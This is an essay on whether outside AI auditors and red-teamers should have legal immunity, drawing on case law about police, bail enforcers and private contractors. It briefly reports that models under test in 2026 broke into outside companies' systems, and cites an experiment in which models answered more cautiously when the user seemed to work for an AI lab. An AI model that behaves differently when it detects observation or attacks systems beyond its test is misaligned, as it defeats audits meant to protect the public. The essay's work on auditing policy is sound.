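# Should AI auditors have legal immunity? What the law on police and bounty hunters suggests

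## What bail enforcers and AI auditors do, and how each can cause loss

An AI auditor is an outside body paid to check an AI system, or its developer's safety practices, against a standard. This work can harm people who never agreed to it, and American law hasn't settled who pays when it does. Police officers and bail enforcers (bounty hunters, private people who find and return defendants who skipped bail) both track people down and arrest them, but courts give police officers legal immunities that they deny to bail enforcers. The question is whether the reasons for that difference should guide who pays when a contracted AI auditor harms someone during a test, or passes a system that later does harm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would make licensed AI verifiers immune from most suits over catastrophic harm.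 In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### How commercial bail works

When a judge sets bail, the defendant can leave jail before trial by putting up a sum of money, which they can lose if they fail to return to court. Many defendants cannot raise the sum, so they turn to a bail bondsman (legally, a surety), a business that guarantees their appearance for a fee. Champion (2022), in *Bounty hunters*, puts this nonrefundable fee at about 10 or 15 percent of the bail.

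If bail is $20,000 and the bondsman charges a 10 percent fee, the defendant pays the bondsman $2,000 and goes home. If the defendant turns up for trial, the bondsman keeps the $2,000 and owes the court nothing. If the defendant flees and isn't brought back by a deadline, the bondsman may forfeit the whole $20,000, a net loss of $18,000. To avoid that loss, the bondsman will often hire a bail enforcer. According to *Bail Bond Agents, Bounty Hunters, and Legal Concerns*, a guide from the legal information website Justia, the enforcer earns a percentage of the bond for a successful capture and nothing otherwise. If they agree on 10 percent, the bondsman pays the enforcer $2,000 for returning the defendant in time, which wipes out the original fee but saves the $20,000. If the defendant gets away, the enforcer earns nothing, however long the search took.

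Enforcers are paid by commission, so they earn nothing extra for double-checking an address. Justia warns that enforcers chasing a fee may go too far and injure the defendant or other people.

### Where the power to recapture comes from

Bail enforcers get their power to arrest from a private contract, not from public office as police officers do. *Abolishing Bounty Hunters* (Hammill, 2022) explains that the defendant passes into the bondsman's legal custody when the bondsman writes the bond, and that the enforcer acts as the bondsman's agent.

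The U.S. Supreme Court gave the classic statement of this power in *Taylor v. Taintor* (1872). It wrote that sureties may seize the defendant "in person or by agent", may pursue him into another state and, "if necessary, may break and enter his house". Instruction manuals for bail enforcers still quote the passage, but it was dicta, meaning that the decision did not need it. The case was about whether sureties owed money on a bond rather than whether they could capture a defendant. Connecticut had charged Edward McGuire with grand larceny and released him on an $8,000 bond. He went to New York, where officers arrested him over a burglary in Maine and sent him there, so he missed his Connecticut court date. His sureties argued that the law itself had made his appearance impossible, but the Court held that they still owed the $8,000.

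Later judges built on them anyway. In 1898 a federal judge held that a bail enforcer could cross a state line and arrest a defendant without a warrant, because the right to do so came from the relationship the parties had created. Hammill agrees with the lawyer Jonathan Drimmer that this is a legal fiction, in which judges treated these powers as implicit in the bail contract. Some modern contracts state the powers explicitly. In either case the contract is between the bondsman and the defendant's side, and has not been signed by the neighbours or by the tenants of a house that the enforcer picks by mistake.

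Commercial bail exists only in the United States and the Philippines, and Illinois, Oregon, Kentucky and Wisconsin abolished it between 1964 and 1979. A 2013 survey that Hammill cites found that four other states, including Texas and Florida, let people who write bail bonds rearrest defendants but barred independent bail enforcers. Eighteen states required a licence, and another eighteen had no rules on who could do the work, although California has since adopted some.

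Bail enforcers cause loss mostly through captures that go wrong. In Montana in 2017, five armed members of a paramilitary group working for a bail company kicked in Eugene Mitchell's door at night and seized him at gunpoint in his bedroom, in front of his wife and their four-year-old daughter. His bail was $1,670, on charges of driving with a suspended licence and without proof of insurance. In Buffalo, New York, the occupants of a home alleged in a 2021 lawsuit that bail enforcers burst in around midnight and held a pregnant woman and a three-year-old at gunpoint while looking for a man who did not live there. One of the enforcers later pleaded guilty to ten misdemeanours.

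People hurt in this way can sue the enforcer, and perhaps the company that hired the enforcer, but they may win and still not be paid. Bail enforcers seldom earn large incomes, and Hammill points out that many states do not regulate them, so an enforcer there may carry no liability insurance.

### What AI auditors and red-teamers do

External auditing and testing of AI is a much newer trade than bail enforcement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. A red-teamer attacks a system, with permission, to find its failures. The nearest established equivalent is penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to break into its own network as real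 intruders would, under agreed rules. Auditing and red-teaming overlap, since a security audit will usually include some attacks on the system.

An AI auditor's client is normally the developer. Brundage and colleagues describe a small group of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, alongside government bodies in the United States and Britain. Developers take part voluntarily and negotiate a separate, confidential contract for almost every engagement. Brundage and colleagues estimate roughly, and with heavy caveats, that a basic audit lasting a few weeks to a few months could cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one $1 million or more.

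Legislators want to make some AI auditing compulsory. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that the Illinois legislature has passed SB 315, which requires independent audits. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety framework. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size could depend on the findings, whereas a bail enforcer's commission depends only on the outcome. The largest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private body that assesses whether their safeguards are adequate.

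Auditors' access to AI systems varies widely. With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and reads the outputs, usually through the same interface that paying customers use. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's workings, such as the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. White-box access includes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Auditors may also ask for training data, source code, logs, interviews with staff, or a version of the model without its safety refusals. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most evaluators still had only black-box access, and that testing rarely lasted more than a few weeks and often lasted only days. The House bill would go much further by requiring developers to give access to their records, personnel and systems.

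Even with that access, auditors would lack an agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that none existed as of September 2026. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

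Who an audit can hurt depends more on what the work touches than on how deep the auditor's access goes. An auditor who reads documents and interviews staff deals only with the client, and the most likely direct loss is a leaked secret. A closed test environment, in which the model attacks mock targets on a network with no route to the internet, keeps any damage inside for as long as the barrier holds. A deployed system has real users and data, and it may be able to run code, send messages or log in to other computers, so an attack that works during the test can affect real people. A supposedly closed environment with a forgotten internet connection carries much the same danger, and in 2026 several models under test did break into outside companies' systems.

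Testers could avoid most of this by never leaving the closed environment, but their results would suffer. Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, whose researchers gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory. Chiodo concludes that auditors have to find ways to sample a model when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that sampling random interactions is enough, because it does not let auditors anticipate new problems. The experiment suggests that testers have a good reason to want realistic conditions, but under those conditions a mistake can affect people outside the test.

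A developer's permission does not remove that risk, because a developer can authorise attacks only on its own systems, not on another company's server. Likewise, a defendant who signs a bail contract cannot consent on behalf of the people next door.

### Who ends up paying

Four legal arrangements recur in the debate, and they differ mainly in who bears the loss. *Immunity* is a rule that defeats a claim even if the defendant did wrong. *Indemnity* is one party's promise to pay what a court orders another to pay. *Insurance* is a similar promise that an insurer sells for a premium. The relevant kind for auditors is professional liability insurance, which covers claims that the insured did professional work carelessly. A *safe harbour* protects conduct from legal action only while the person meets stated conditions.

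Suppose a red-teamer is testing a developer's AI agent and carelessly leaves it connected to the internet. The agent deletes the records of a shipping company that has no link to the red-teamer or the developer, and the company spends $500,000 restoring them. Assume the company could prove all of this in court.

| Arrangement | The shipping company's claim | Who bears the $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
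| Ordinary liability, no cover | Succeeds against the red-teamer | The red-teamer, as far as its money goes |
| Insurance | Succeeds | The insurer, apart from the deductible and anything above the policy limit |
| Indemnity from the developer | Succeeds | The developer, if it is solvent and keeps its promise |
| Immunity | Fails | The shipping company |
| Safe harbour that covers outsiders' claims | Fails if the red-teamer met the conditions, succeeds if not | The shipping company or the red-teamer, accordingly |

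Insurance and indemnity don't reduce the victim's claim, and they make it more likely that there is money to pay it. In *Taylor v. Taintor*, someone had given McGuire's sureties $8,000 to cover their loss, and the Court held that this had no effect on what they owed Connecticut. An indemnity can also come from the person being captured. Mitchell's bail contract in Montana required him to cover the bail company for injuries arising from his own capture, and to waive any claim over entry into his home. A federal judge held those clauses void under a Montana statute because they could have shielded the company even from the consequences of wilful acts.

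Safe harbours vary most, and their effect depends largely on whose claims they block. One that only stops the developer from suing its own tester would not affect the shipping company's case, while one that blocks outsiders' claims works as immunity for anyone who follows the rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices, and say the protection should not create a gap in liability.

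### Harm done by a test and harm missed by an audit

The deleted shipping records are an example of *harm done by a test*, which is loss caused by the testing itself. *Harm missed by an audit* is loss caused by a system that an auditor wrongly passed. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for a basic audit, in which an auditor with three weeks of access through the public interface finds no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. If a criminal then used that system for such an attack, the auditor would have damaged nothing directly, and the loss would have followed from the developer's decision to release the system and the criminal's decision to misuse it. A victim who sued the auditor would have to show that a competent audit would have found the danger and that the developer would have acted on the finding. The possible loss is also much larger than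 from a test, because it grows with the number of people the released system can reach, while most tests affect a limited set of computers.

Almost all lawsuits against bail enforcers are about the first kind of harm, done in the course of the work. The suits that Hammill recounts arise from broken doors and armed searches. Enforcers don't certify anything, so no one suffers a loss by relying on their opinion. If an enforcer fails to find the defendant, the enforcer earns no commission and the bondsman forfeits the bond. The law on bail enforcers is therefore a useful guide for tests that injure outsiders, but much less useful for audits that miss a danger. An auditor who misses a danger is more like the bondsman, who vouches for someone and risks money on that promise. But the bondsman guarantees only that the defendant will come to court, and the bond does not pay the victims of a crime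 that the defendant commits while free.

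## Why courts shield police officers and not bail enforcers

When an American police officer violates someone's federal rights, the victim can sue for damages under Section 1983, an 1871 law that allows suits against people acting under state authority. The officer's usual defence is qualified immunity. A judge asks whether the officer violated a constitutional or federal statutory right and, if so, whether the law was already so clear that any reasonable officer would have known the conduct was unlawful. An officer who wins on either point owes no damages. Judges try to decide the immunity question early, because the immunity is meant to spare officials the lawsuit as well as the damages.

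Section 1983 provides no immunity. Judges added it because they assumed that Congress in 1871 meant to keep officials' existing protections. That leaves open whether private people who do similar work can also claim immunity, as a bail bondsman from South Carolina tried to do in 2012.

### The search of Shirley Gregg's house

Jon Ham had posted a $20,000 bond for Tyis Rose, whom police had arrested for assault with intent to kill. Rose missed his court date, and Ham spent months looking for him around his parents' community. Shirley Gregg lived about a mile and a half from Rose's parents and knew the family slightly. She had rheumatoid arthritis and several replaced joints and rarely left home.

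According to Judge Diaz's opinion in *Gregg v. Ham* (2012), Ham then chased Rose's car until it stopped on Gregg's property, and fired several shotgun blasts over Rose's head as Rose ran into the woods. Ham said he watched the house that evening and saw Rose go in. Two days later, at 7:30 a.m., he came back with several other bondsmen and a sheriff's deputy, Justin Yelton. Ham had called the sheriff's department "to make sure there were no problems", but nobody had asked for a search warrant.

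Gregg was in bed. She called through the door that nobody else was inside. By her account, Ham shook the door and said he was coming in whether or not she let him. She could see his shotgun, so she opened the door. Ham searched the house with the gun raised to chest or head height, didn't find Rose, and shouted questions at Gregg until she cried and the deputy asked him to stop. He returned later that day to tell her he had raised the reward. Afterwards, a psychologist diagnosed her with post-traumatic stress disorder.

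Gregg sued Ham, his company, the deputy and the sheriff's department. The deputy and the department settled. Ham argued that Gregg had agreed to the search, but the jury found that Ham could not reasonably have believed she had. It awarded her $50,000 in compensation for the assault and only nominal compensation for the Section 1983 and trespass claims. It also awarded her $50,000 in punitive damages, of which $30,000 was for the Section 1983 claim and $10,000 each for assault and trespass.

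On appeal, Ham argued that the trial judge had mishandled his qualified immunity defence by leaving a legal question to the jury. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, the Virginias and the Carolinas, rejected this argument because a bail bondsman is not entitled to qualified immunity, and it upheld the whole award.

Immunity would have done little for Ham anyway. Diaz pointed out in a footnote that Ham would have failed the test for qualified immunity even if he had been eligible for it, because the rule against searching a home without a warrant or consent was well established. A police officer who did the same thing would have lost for the same reason. Qualified immunity is also a defence only to the federal claim. State-law claims for assault and trespass accounted for $70,000 of the $100,000, and Ham would have owed that sum even with immunity.

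### The test: history, then policy

The Fourth Circuit took its test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997). Ronnie Lee McKnight, a prisoner in a privately run Tennessee prison, alleged that two guards injured him with extremely tight restraints. The justices held, five to four, that guards employed by a private company could not claim the qualified immunity available to guards employed by the state.

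Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, first looked for a firmly rooted tradition of immunity. Private contractors had run American jails since the eighteenth century, and in the nineteenth some states leased their entire prison systems to businesses. Courts had let prisoners and their families sue those businesses. In one Georgia case, a wife recovered damages from a contractor for her husband's death on a chain gang. Breyer found no evidence that the law had given the companies or their staff any special protection.

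He called the second step, policy, a closer question. The Court had given three reasons for protecting officials. Fear of lawsuits can make them timid when the public needs them to act firmly. It can also discourage able people from entering public service, and the lawsuits themselves distract officials from their duties.

Breyer thought timidity was the most important of the three, and he argued that the market already dealt with it. A prison company whose guards are too rough pays damages, which raise its costs and may lose it the contract. If its guards are too timid, it can lose the contract to a rival that keeps better order. Tennessee's first contract ran for only three years, so the company faced a real risk of being replaced. A government department is less able to correct its guards, because voters seldom think about individual guards and civil service rules limit how far managers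 can reward or punish them.

On recruitment, Breyer noted that Tennessee required the company to carry enough insurance to compensate victims of civil rights violations. This made it more likely that someone other than the guard would pay, and the company could also offer higher wages to offset any remaining risk. Breyer conceded that lawsuits might well distract guards, but said that qualified immunity was never meant to remove every distraction and that the risk of distraction could not justify immunity by itself.

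Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent rejected the market argument. He wrote that the state is the only buyer of prison services and spends other people's money, so replacing a contractor is a political decision. If officials did choose like ordinary customers, they would choose mostly on price. Lawsuits raise a contractor's costs, so its guards would learn to avoid confrontations, and private guards would need immunity more than public ones. He also rejected the insurance argument, because premiums rise with claims. Scalia thought the guards' function should have settled the case, because they did the same work as state guards, with the same powers and duties.

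His objection is serious for any contractor that answers to a single cost-conscious buyer. It is weaker in the bail trade, because a bondsman can lose the bond if the defendant stays free and so has good reason to hire someone energetic.

### Applying the test to bail

Diaz found no history of immunity for bondsmen. Earlier courts had rejected the idea that bondsmen act as an arm of the court, treating the power to recapture as a private right that comes with the bond. Diaz also held that the policy reasons for immunity did not apply. Lawsuits against bondsmen would not disrupt a public function, because the police have their own duty to catch fugitives whatever the bondsman does. Bondsmen also work mainly for profit, and he quoted a Kansas federal judge's view that the money would "ensure an ample number of qualified persons" willing to take the risks of the job.

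The profit motive therefore answers two of the three reasons. It makes bondsmen keen, so they don't need protection from timidity, and it attracts enough of them to the trade. But it does not make them careful with strangers, and here the bail trade is worse placed than the prison company. A state that buys prison services has at least some interest in how the guards treat prisoners. A bondsman who hires an enforcer is paying for a capture, and he cares about damage to the neighbours' doors mainly because somebody may have to pay for it.

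Some invented figures show why liability matters so much in that position. Suppose an enforcer has a tip about an address, and there is a 1 percent chance that the wrong family lives there. Watching the house for another day would show who lives there and cost the enforcer $300 in time. If raiding the wrong family leads to a $100,000 judgment, skipping the check has an expected cost of $1,000, so the extra day is worth it. If the enforcer is immune, the check costs $300 and saves the enforcer nothing. Liability gives the enforcer a reason to check only if the enforcer has money or insurance to lose.

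Ham was the bondsman himself, with $20,000 of his own at stake, and *Gregg* did not decide whether an enforcer hired by a bondsman has immunity. Still, the reasoning extends easily to hired enforcers. They act as the bondsman's agents, so it would be odd for them to have a protection that the bondsman lacks. The cases show no separate tradition of immunity for them, and being paid by commission gives them, if anything, a stronger profit motive.

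The extension would be doubtful if the police had asked the enforcer for help. In explaining why Ham lost, Diaz stressed that Ham did not work for the sheriff's department, had called the deputy, and ran the search. An enforcer whom a sheriff summoned and directed would have a much better claim to immunity, partly because of a Supreme Court decision issued weeks before *Gregg*.

### The private lawyer who was protected

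Nicholas Delia, a firefighter in Rialto, California, missed three weeks of work after falling ill at a toxic spill. The city suspected that he was using the time to work on his house, and private investigators saw him buying rolls of insulation. Rialto hired Steve Filarsky, an employment lawyer in private practice, to question him. Delia said he hadn't installed the insulation yet. Filarsky ordered him to bring the rolls out of his house for inspection, although Delia's lawyer had repeatedly threatened to sue Filarsky personally if he did.

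Delia did sue, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the order had violated the Fourth Amendment but that the law had not clearly prohibited it at the time. The court therefore granted immunity to the fire chief and two other officials, but not to Filarsky, because he was not a city employee. In *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), Chief Justice Roberts wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that this was a mistake, and that immunity should not depend on whether someone works for the government full-time or on some other basis.

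There was much more historical evidence than in the prison case. American government in 1871 was small and relied heavily on part-timers. Shopkeepers served as postmasters, and private lawyers, including Abraham Lincoln, took appointments as prosecutors. Justices of the peace earned fees from the parties before them and had the same immunity as any other judge. When a sheriff called on local men to help carry out a warrant, they had the same legal protection as he did.

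Roberts then found that all three policy reasons applied. A city wants decisive judgment from a hired investigator as much as from a salaried one. Specialists with other clients can turn the city down, and are more likely to if they alone could be held liable for a decision made with immune officials. A suit against Filarsky would also draw in the fire chief and his colleagues as witnesses. Roberts did not discuss whether Rialto could have addressed the second concern by promising to pay any judgment against Filarsky, although the Court had given weight to that kind of protection in the prison guards' case.

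The clearest difference between the two cases is that Filarsky was carrying out a city's investigation alongside city officials, with an order signed by the fire chief, while Ham was protecting his own $20,000. The profit motive, which takes up so much of the reasoning in *Gregg*, cannot distinguish them, because Filarsky was also working for money and the old justices of the peace lived on fees.

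Roberts drew a similar line when he explained an earlier case, *Wyatt v. Cole* (1992). There a man had used a state law to make the local sheriff seize property from his former business partner, and the Court refused him immunity. He had used the machinery of government for a private end, so protecting him would not have helped any official do a better job. The prison guards are harder to place, because they carried out a public function under a public contract. Roberts distinguished them on narrower grounds: their employer was a large firm, organised to run a whole institution for profit, with little direct supervision and with rivals who could take its place. Breyer had himself left open the position of a private person who works briefly with a government body or under close official supervision. (A separate doctrine, named after the *Yearsley* case, protects some contractors who carry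 out the federal government's instructions.)

### What commentators and later courts made of it

Several commentators thought *Filarsky* had changed the law substantially. Joondeph's *Opinion analysis* described it as creating a presumption of qualified immunity for private actors. On his blog Nahmod Law (2012), the civil rights scholar Sheldon Nahmod called the opinion quite broad and suggested that the prison ruling was now an outlier. He also noted that Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but warned that it did not mean that everyone who works for the government in some capacity may claim immunity. She wanted courts to decide such cases as they arose.

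Her caution proved more accurate: a year later, Nahmod Law (2013) reported that the Fourth Circuit in *Gregg* and the Sixth Circuit in another case had both refused immunity, contrary to his earlier suggestion. The Fifth Circuit has since granted immunity to psychiatrists employed by Tulane University who worked in a state mental hospital (*Perniciaro v. Lea*, 2018), but refused it to a social worker employed by a for-profit company that provided health care in a county jail (*Sanchez v. Oliver*, 2021). Those two outcomes fit the distinction between someone who joins a government team and someone who works for a business that has taken over a task.

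Corbin argues in *An Unqualified Applicant* that the test comes down to whether a person's pay is public or private. She thinks this is unfair to bondsmen because they do the same work as police officers who get immunity. She would have courts look only at the function a person performs, much as Scalia wanted.

The prison case is awkward for the first half of her argument. Tennessee's taxpayers ultimately funded those guards, and the guards still lost. Corbin could answer that a private company paid their wages, but then the test depends on who employs and directs the person, which is a more defensible test than the source of the money. The second half is stronger. Catching a fugitive is the same act whoever does it, and the fugitive's neighbours face the same danger. But comparing only the function ignores the limits that come with a police job. An officer needs a warrant, consent or an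 emergency to enter a home, and answers to a department. Enforcers have mostly escaped the constitutional rules, so giving them an officer's immunity would leave them with more freedom than the police have.

### Suing an enforcer who works without police

Immunity under Section 1983 matters to an enforcer only if the victim can sue under Section 1983. The statute applies to people who act under colour of state law, and most courts have held that bail enforcers do so only if the police take part.

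In the leading case, Grady Ouzts had left for California while on $2,500 bail in Las Vegas, where he was charged with obtaining money under false pretences. The couple who had promised to cover the bond asked a court in Long Beach for permission to take him back, and the court told them to get a Nevada warrant first. Instead, they and the bondsman hired Wilfred Lagatella, a skip tracer (someone who finds people who have jumped bail). Lagatella and an assistant seized Ouzts at home by force, and according to Ouzts they showed badges and claimed to be special officers. The bondsman and the couple then drove him to Las Vegas, where prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

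In *Ouzts v. Maryland National Insurance Company* (1974), Judge Trask held for the majority of the Ninth Circuit's judges that none of this was state action. California had made it a crime for an out-of-state bondsman to take someone away without a court order, so the men could hardly have been using California's authority. The bondsman was not an arm of the Nevada court either, because bondsmen are in business to make money. Trask added that people who commit private wrongs like these can still be liable in state courts.

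Five of the thirteen judges dissented. Judge Shirley Hufstedler, writing for four of them, argued that California had given bondsmen an arrest power that ordinary citizens lack, that Lagatella had relied on it, and that misusing a state power still counts as using it. She also pointed out that bondsmen save the state the cost of housing and guarding defendants before trial. Strangely, the majority's approach makes an enforcer harder to sue for violating federal rights if he openly breaks the state's rules on recapture.

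Police help can make a bondsman a state actor. In Maryland, bondsman Nicholas Pantazes went with officers to Betty Jackson's house to look for her son. By her account, he forced the door into her, cutting her arm, and kneed her in the thigh. When she asked Officer Allan Goldberg whether Pantazes could break down her doors, Goldberg replied that Pantazes "can do whatever he wants" and held her back while the search went on. In *Jackson v. Pantazes* (1987), Chief Judge Winter ruled that Goldberg's help was enough to make Pantazes a state actor. Winter also suggested a broader ground, that bondsmen and Maryland's courts depend on each other, but Corbin notes that other circuits have been reluctant to treat bondsmen as state actors without such blatant police participation. In *Vance v. Lightner* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia still described the Maryland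 ruling as holding bondsmen liable under certain circumstances.

Ham called the sheriff because he wanted a deputy there to prevent trouble, but the deputy's presence turned a private search into one that Gregg could challenge under federal law. A bondsman in that position takes on the state's obligations without its immunity, while the officer beside him has both. Roberts worried about the same risk for Filarsky. Dixon (2024), in *Case Summaries*, describes a recent case in which a deputy got involved when a private company repossessed a car in North Carolina. The Fourth Circuit gave the deputy immunity because no clearly established rule limited police involvement in a private repossession.

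Some members of Congress wanted federal civil rights law to cover bail enforcers. At the House Judiciary Committee's hearing on the *Bounty Hunter Responsibility Act of 1999* (2000), Representative Asa Hutchinson described the case of Betty Caballero, whom an enforcer beat in Texas in 1995 while looking for another woman. She miscarried the next day, and a judge ruled that the federal civil rights laws did not apply. Hutchinson's bill would have declared every bail enforcer to be acting under colour of state law, though it excused a bondsman who had taken all reasonable steps to check the enforcer's licence. Representative Peter Deutsch of Florida replied that his state's tort law already punished such abuses and that the bill would raise the industry's insurance costs. Congress never passed it.

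Deutsch was right that tort law applies. Someone whose door an enforcer breaks can sue for trespass, assault or false imprisonment without having to show state action. The enforcer has one defence, the bondsman's privilege to seize a defendant who is out on bail. Unlike an immunity, this privilege means that taking the right person with reasonable force is not a wrong. The privilege would have helped Ham if Rose had sued him over the capture. It did not protect him against Gregg, who had signed no bail contract and was not hiding anyone.

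People can also bring ordinary claims against the businesses behind a raid. After armed enforcers stormed Eugene Mitchell's bedroom in Montana, he and his wife sued for assault, trespass and false imprisonment, according to the ACLU of Montana's *Mitchell and Meuchell vs. First Call* (2019). The ACLU's *Settlement Reached Between Bail Companies and Montana Couple Terrorized By Bounty Hunters* reports that the bail companies settled.

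### How much immunity protects police in practice

All of this assumes that, without qualified immunity, lawsuits could ruin police officers financially. Scalia had cast doubt on that in the prison case, remarking that damages against public prison managers come out of "the public purse". Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, later collected figures on who pays.

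For *Police Indemnification* (2014), Schwartz gathered records from 44 large police agencies and 37 small and mid-sized ones. Governments paid about 99.98 percent of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil rights suits against officers. At that rate, officers would contribute $20 towards an award the size of Gregg's. No officer paid a punitive award. Employers usually covered officers even where law or policy forbade it or after firing them.

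Schwartz then examined how often the immunity ends a case. *How Qualified Immunity Fails* (2017) covers 1,183 suits against state and local law enforcement defendants in five federal districts over two years. Defendants could have raised qualified immunity in 979 of them, and judges dismissed 38 of those (3.9 percent) on that ground. Only seven of the 38 ended before the parties had to start exchanging evidence, so if the immunity is meant to spare officers the burden of litigation, it seldom does.

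There are two good replies to these numbers. First, a count of dismissals misses the suits that lawyers never file and the settlements they accept for less because they fear losing on immunity. When Schwartz surveyed and interviewed plaintiffs' lawyers, they told her that immunity makes cases riskier and more expensive but does not reliably screen out the weak ones. Second, *Qualified Immunity and Federalism* (2020), by the law professors Aaron Nielson and Christopher Walker, argues that states and cities promised to cover officers knowing that qualified immunity would limit the bill. If courts abolished it, some governments might become less generous. That may be true, but even on this argument, officers' day-to-day security comes from their employer's promise to cover them.

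The employer's promise to pay also leaves the victim's claim intact, while immunity defeats it. Since the employer would have paid almost any award, most of the money immunity saves goes to the employer. The fear that lawsuits will scare off recruits or make officers timid is therefore a weaker argument for immunity than the courts have assumed, at least where someone else reliably pays. A bail enforcer has no city treasury to rely on and must get the same protection from an insurer or a bondsman.

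### The questions a court would ask of any private examiner

The cases supply most of a test for anyone whom others hire to inspect, investigate or check, and Schwartz's findings add the question of who pays:

- Did the law traditionally protect people who did this work, or the nearest older version of it, when they did it privately?
- Is the examiner carrying out a government's task under its direction, as Filarsky was, or serving a private client's interests?
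- Would fear of lawsuits make the examiner too timid, and would clients or competitors punish that timidity? If the client would rather have a timid examiner, as Scalia thought a cost-conscious state would, competition makes the problem worse.
- Would capable people refuse the work, even with higher fees, insurance or a promise from the client to cover them?
- Would suits against the examiner tie up public officials as well?
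- If the examiner loses in court, who will actually pay, and does that person have any control over how carefully the examiner works?
- If the examiner is immune, who else can the injured person sue?

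## The case for ordinary liability backed by insurance

An AI auditor is a business that chooses its clients and sets its fees. On the simplest view, it should pay for the damage it carelessly causes, as a bail enforcer must. Most of the factors that courts considered in the cases of Ham and the Tennessee prison guards also weigh against immunity for an auditor hired by a developer. The trade is too new to have a tradition of immunity. The client is a private company, and no public official directs the work. Fees of several hundred thousand dollars should attract capable people even after they pay for insurance.

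The best argument for this view is the case of the shipping company that lost its records during a test. The company had no say in the test and received none of the fee. The red-teamer could have checked the network connection before starting and added the cost of insurance to the developer's bill. If the red-teamer is immune, the shipping company subsidises a service that the developer bought.

For losses of that size, insurance need not cost much. Suppose, with invented figures, that one test in 200 causes an outsider a $500,000 loss. The expected loss is $2,500 per test. If the insurer doubles that to cover its expenses and profit, the premium is $5,000, or 1 percent of a $500,000 fee. An insurer that knew little about the trade might assume that accidents were ten times as common and charge $50,000, which would be a noticeable expense for a developer but one it could afford.

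An insurer also has a reason to supervise the people it covers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives older examples in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). Insurers built the inspection system for boilers and pressure vessels, and they have long made aviation cover depend on airworthiness and pilots' qualifications. An insurer of red-teamers could likewise refuse to cover a test until someone had confirmed that the test network had no route to the internet.

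### What an auditor owes to strangers now

Auditors already face much of this liability. Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. According to a Lawfare article about AI developers, a company owes this duty, even without a contract, to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The same duty applies to a red-teamer who leaves a hostile agent connected to the internet. The victim has to prove that the red-teamer was careless and that this caused the loss.

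The shipping company might still lose its case because its loss may count as purely financial. American courts usually reject negligence claims by strangers for such losses, and they have disagreed about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. An agent that breaks into a server and destroys a company's records seems to fit that description. But Ramakrishnan is proposing a change in the law, and an auditor's lawyer would argue that courts haven't yet adopted it.

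An auditor who misses a danger is in a different position, because someone else's product does the damage. The closest rule is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that many state courts follow. It applies to someone who agrees to perform a service for a client and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect other people. If that person does the work carelessly and an outsider suffers physical harm, the outsider can recover in any of three situations:

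- the careless work increased the risk of harm;
- the person had taken over a duty that the client owed to the outsider;
- the client or the outsider relied on the work, and the harm resulted from that reliance.

Suppose an auditor carelessly reports that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer releases the model, and a criminal uses it to make one. The audit probably did not increase the risk in the sense the rule requires, because the model was as dangerous before the audit as after it. The auditor also did not take over the developer's duty to build a safe product, since it only agreed to check the model. The victims' best argument is that the developer relied on the audit when it released the model. They would need evidence that a bad result would have stopped the release, and a developer that had already announced a launch date would not be a convincing witness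 on that point.

Section 324A is also limited to physical harm. A company that lost money to fraudsters using the same model would get no help from it. (Investors who rely on a careless accountant have separate rules.)

Both kinds of claim also require a court to decide what a careful auditor would have done, and the profession has no agreed standard. Without one, it is harder for a victim to prove carelessness and for a conscientious auditor to know how much testing is enough. This uncertainty is a fair complaint about ordinary liability, but a published standard would address it more directly than immunity would.

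### What the developer's contract changes

The auditor's contract with the developer sets out what the two companies owe each other. If the auditor leaks a trade secret or crashes the developer's live service, the developer can sue for breach of contract. Consultants commonly cap this liability, often at the amount of their fee. With a $500,000 cap, an auditor whose careless test costs the developer $3 million in lost business would owe $500,000.

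The shipping company did not sign that contract, so the cap does not limit its claim. The company may even benefit slightly, because the cap leaves the auditor with more money to pay outsiders.

An indemnity from the developer could help an outsider far more. The largest developers have much more money than any specialist evaluator, and a developer that promises to cover outsiders' claims has good reason to make sure the test is safe. But courts often require very clear language before they let a business pass on the cost of its own negligence, so a general promise to cover "claims arising from the audit" may not extend to the auditor's own negligence.

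An indemnity can also compromise the auditor's independence. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission has long taken the position that an accountant is not independent of a public company that has agreed to indemnify the accountant for its own negligence. The concern is that an accountant with that protection has less reason to be thorough. Indemnifying a red-teamer for accidents during a test seems less troubling, because it doesn't reward the red-teamer for approving the system. Indemnifying the red-teamer for wrongly approving the system raises the same concern as the accountant's indemnity. A sensible contract could cover accidents but not mistaken approvals, leaving an insurer to cover missed dangers.

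Outsiders cannot know in advance what these confidential contracts provide. Brundage and colleagues list clear liability rules among the things frontier auditing needs.

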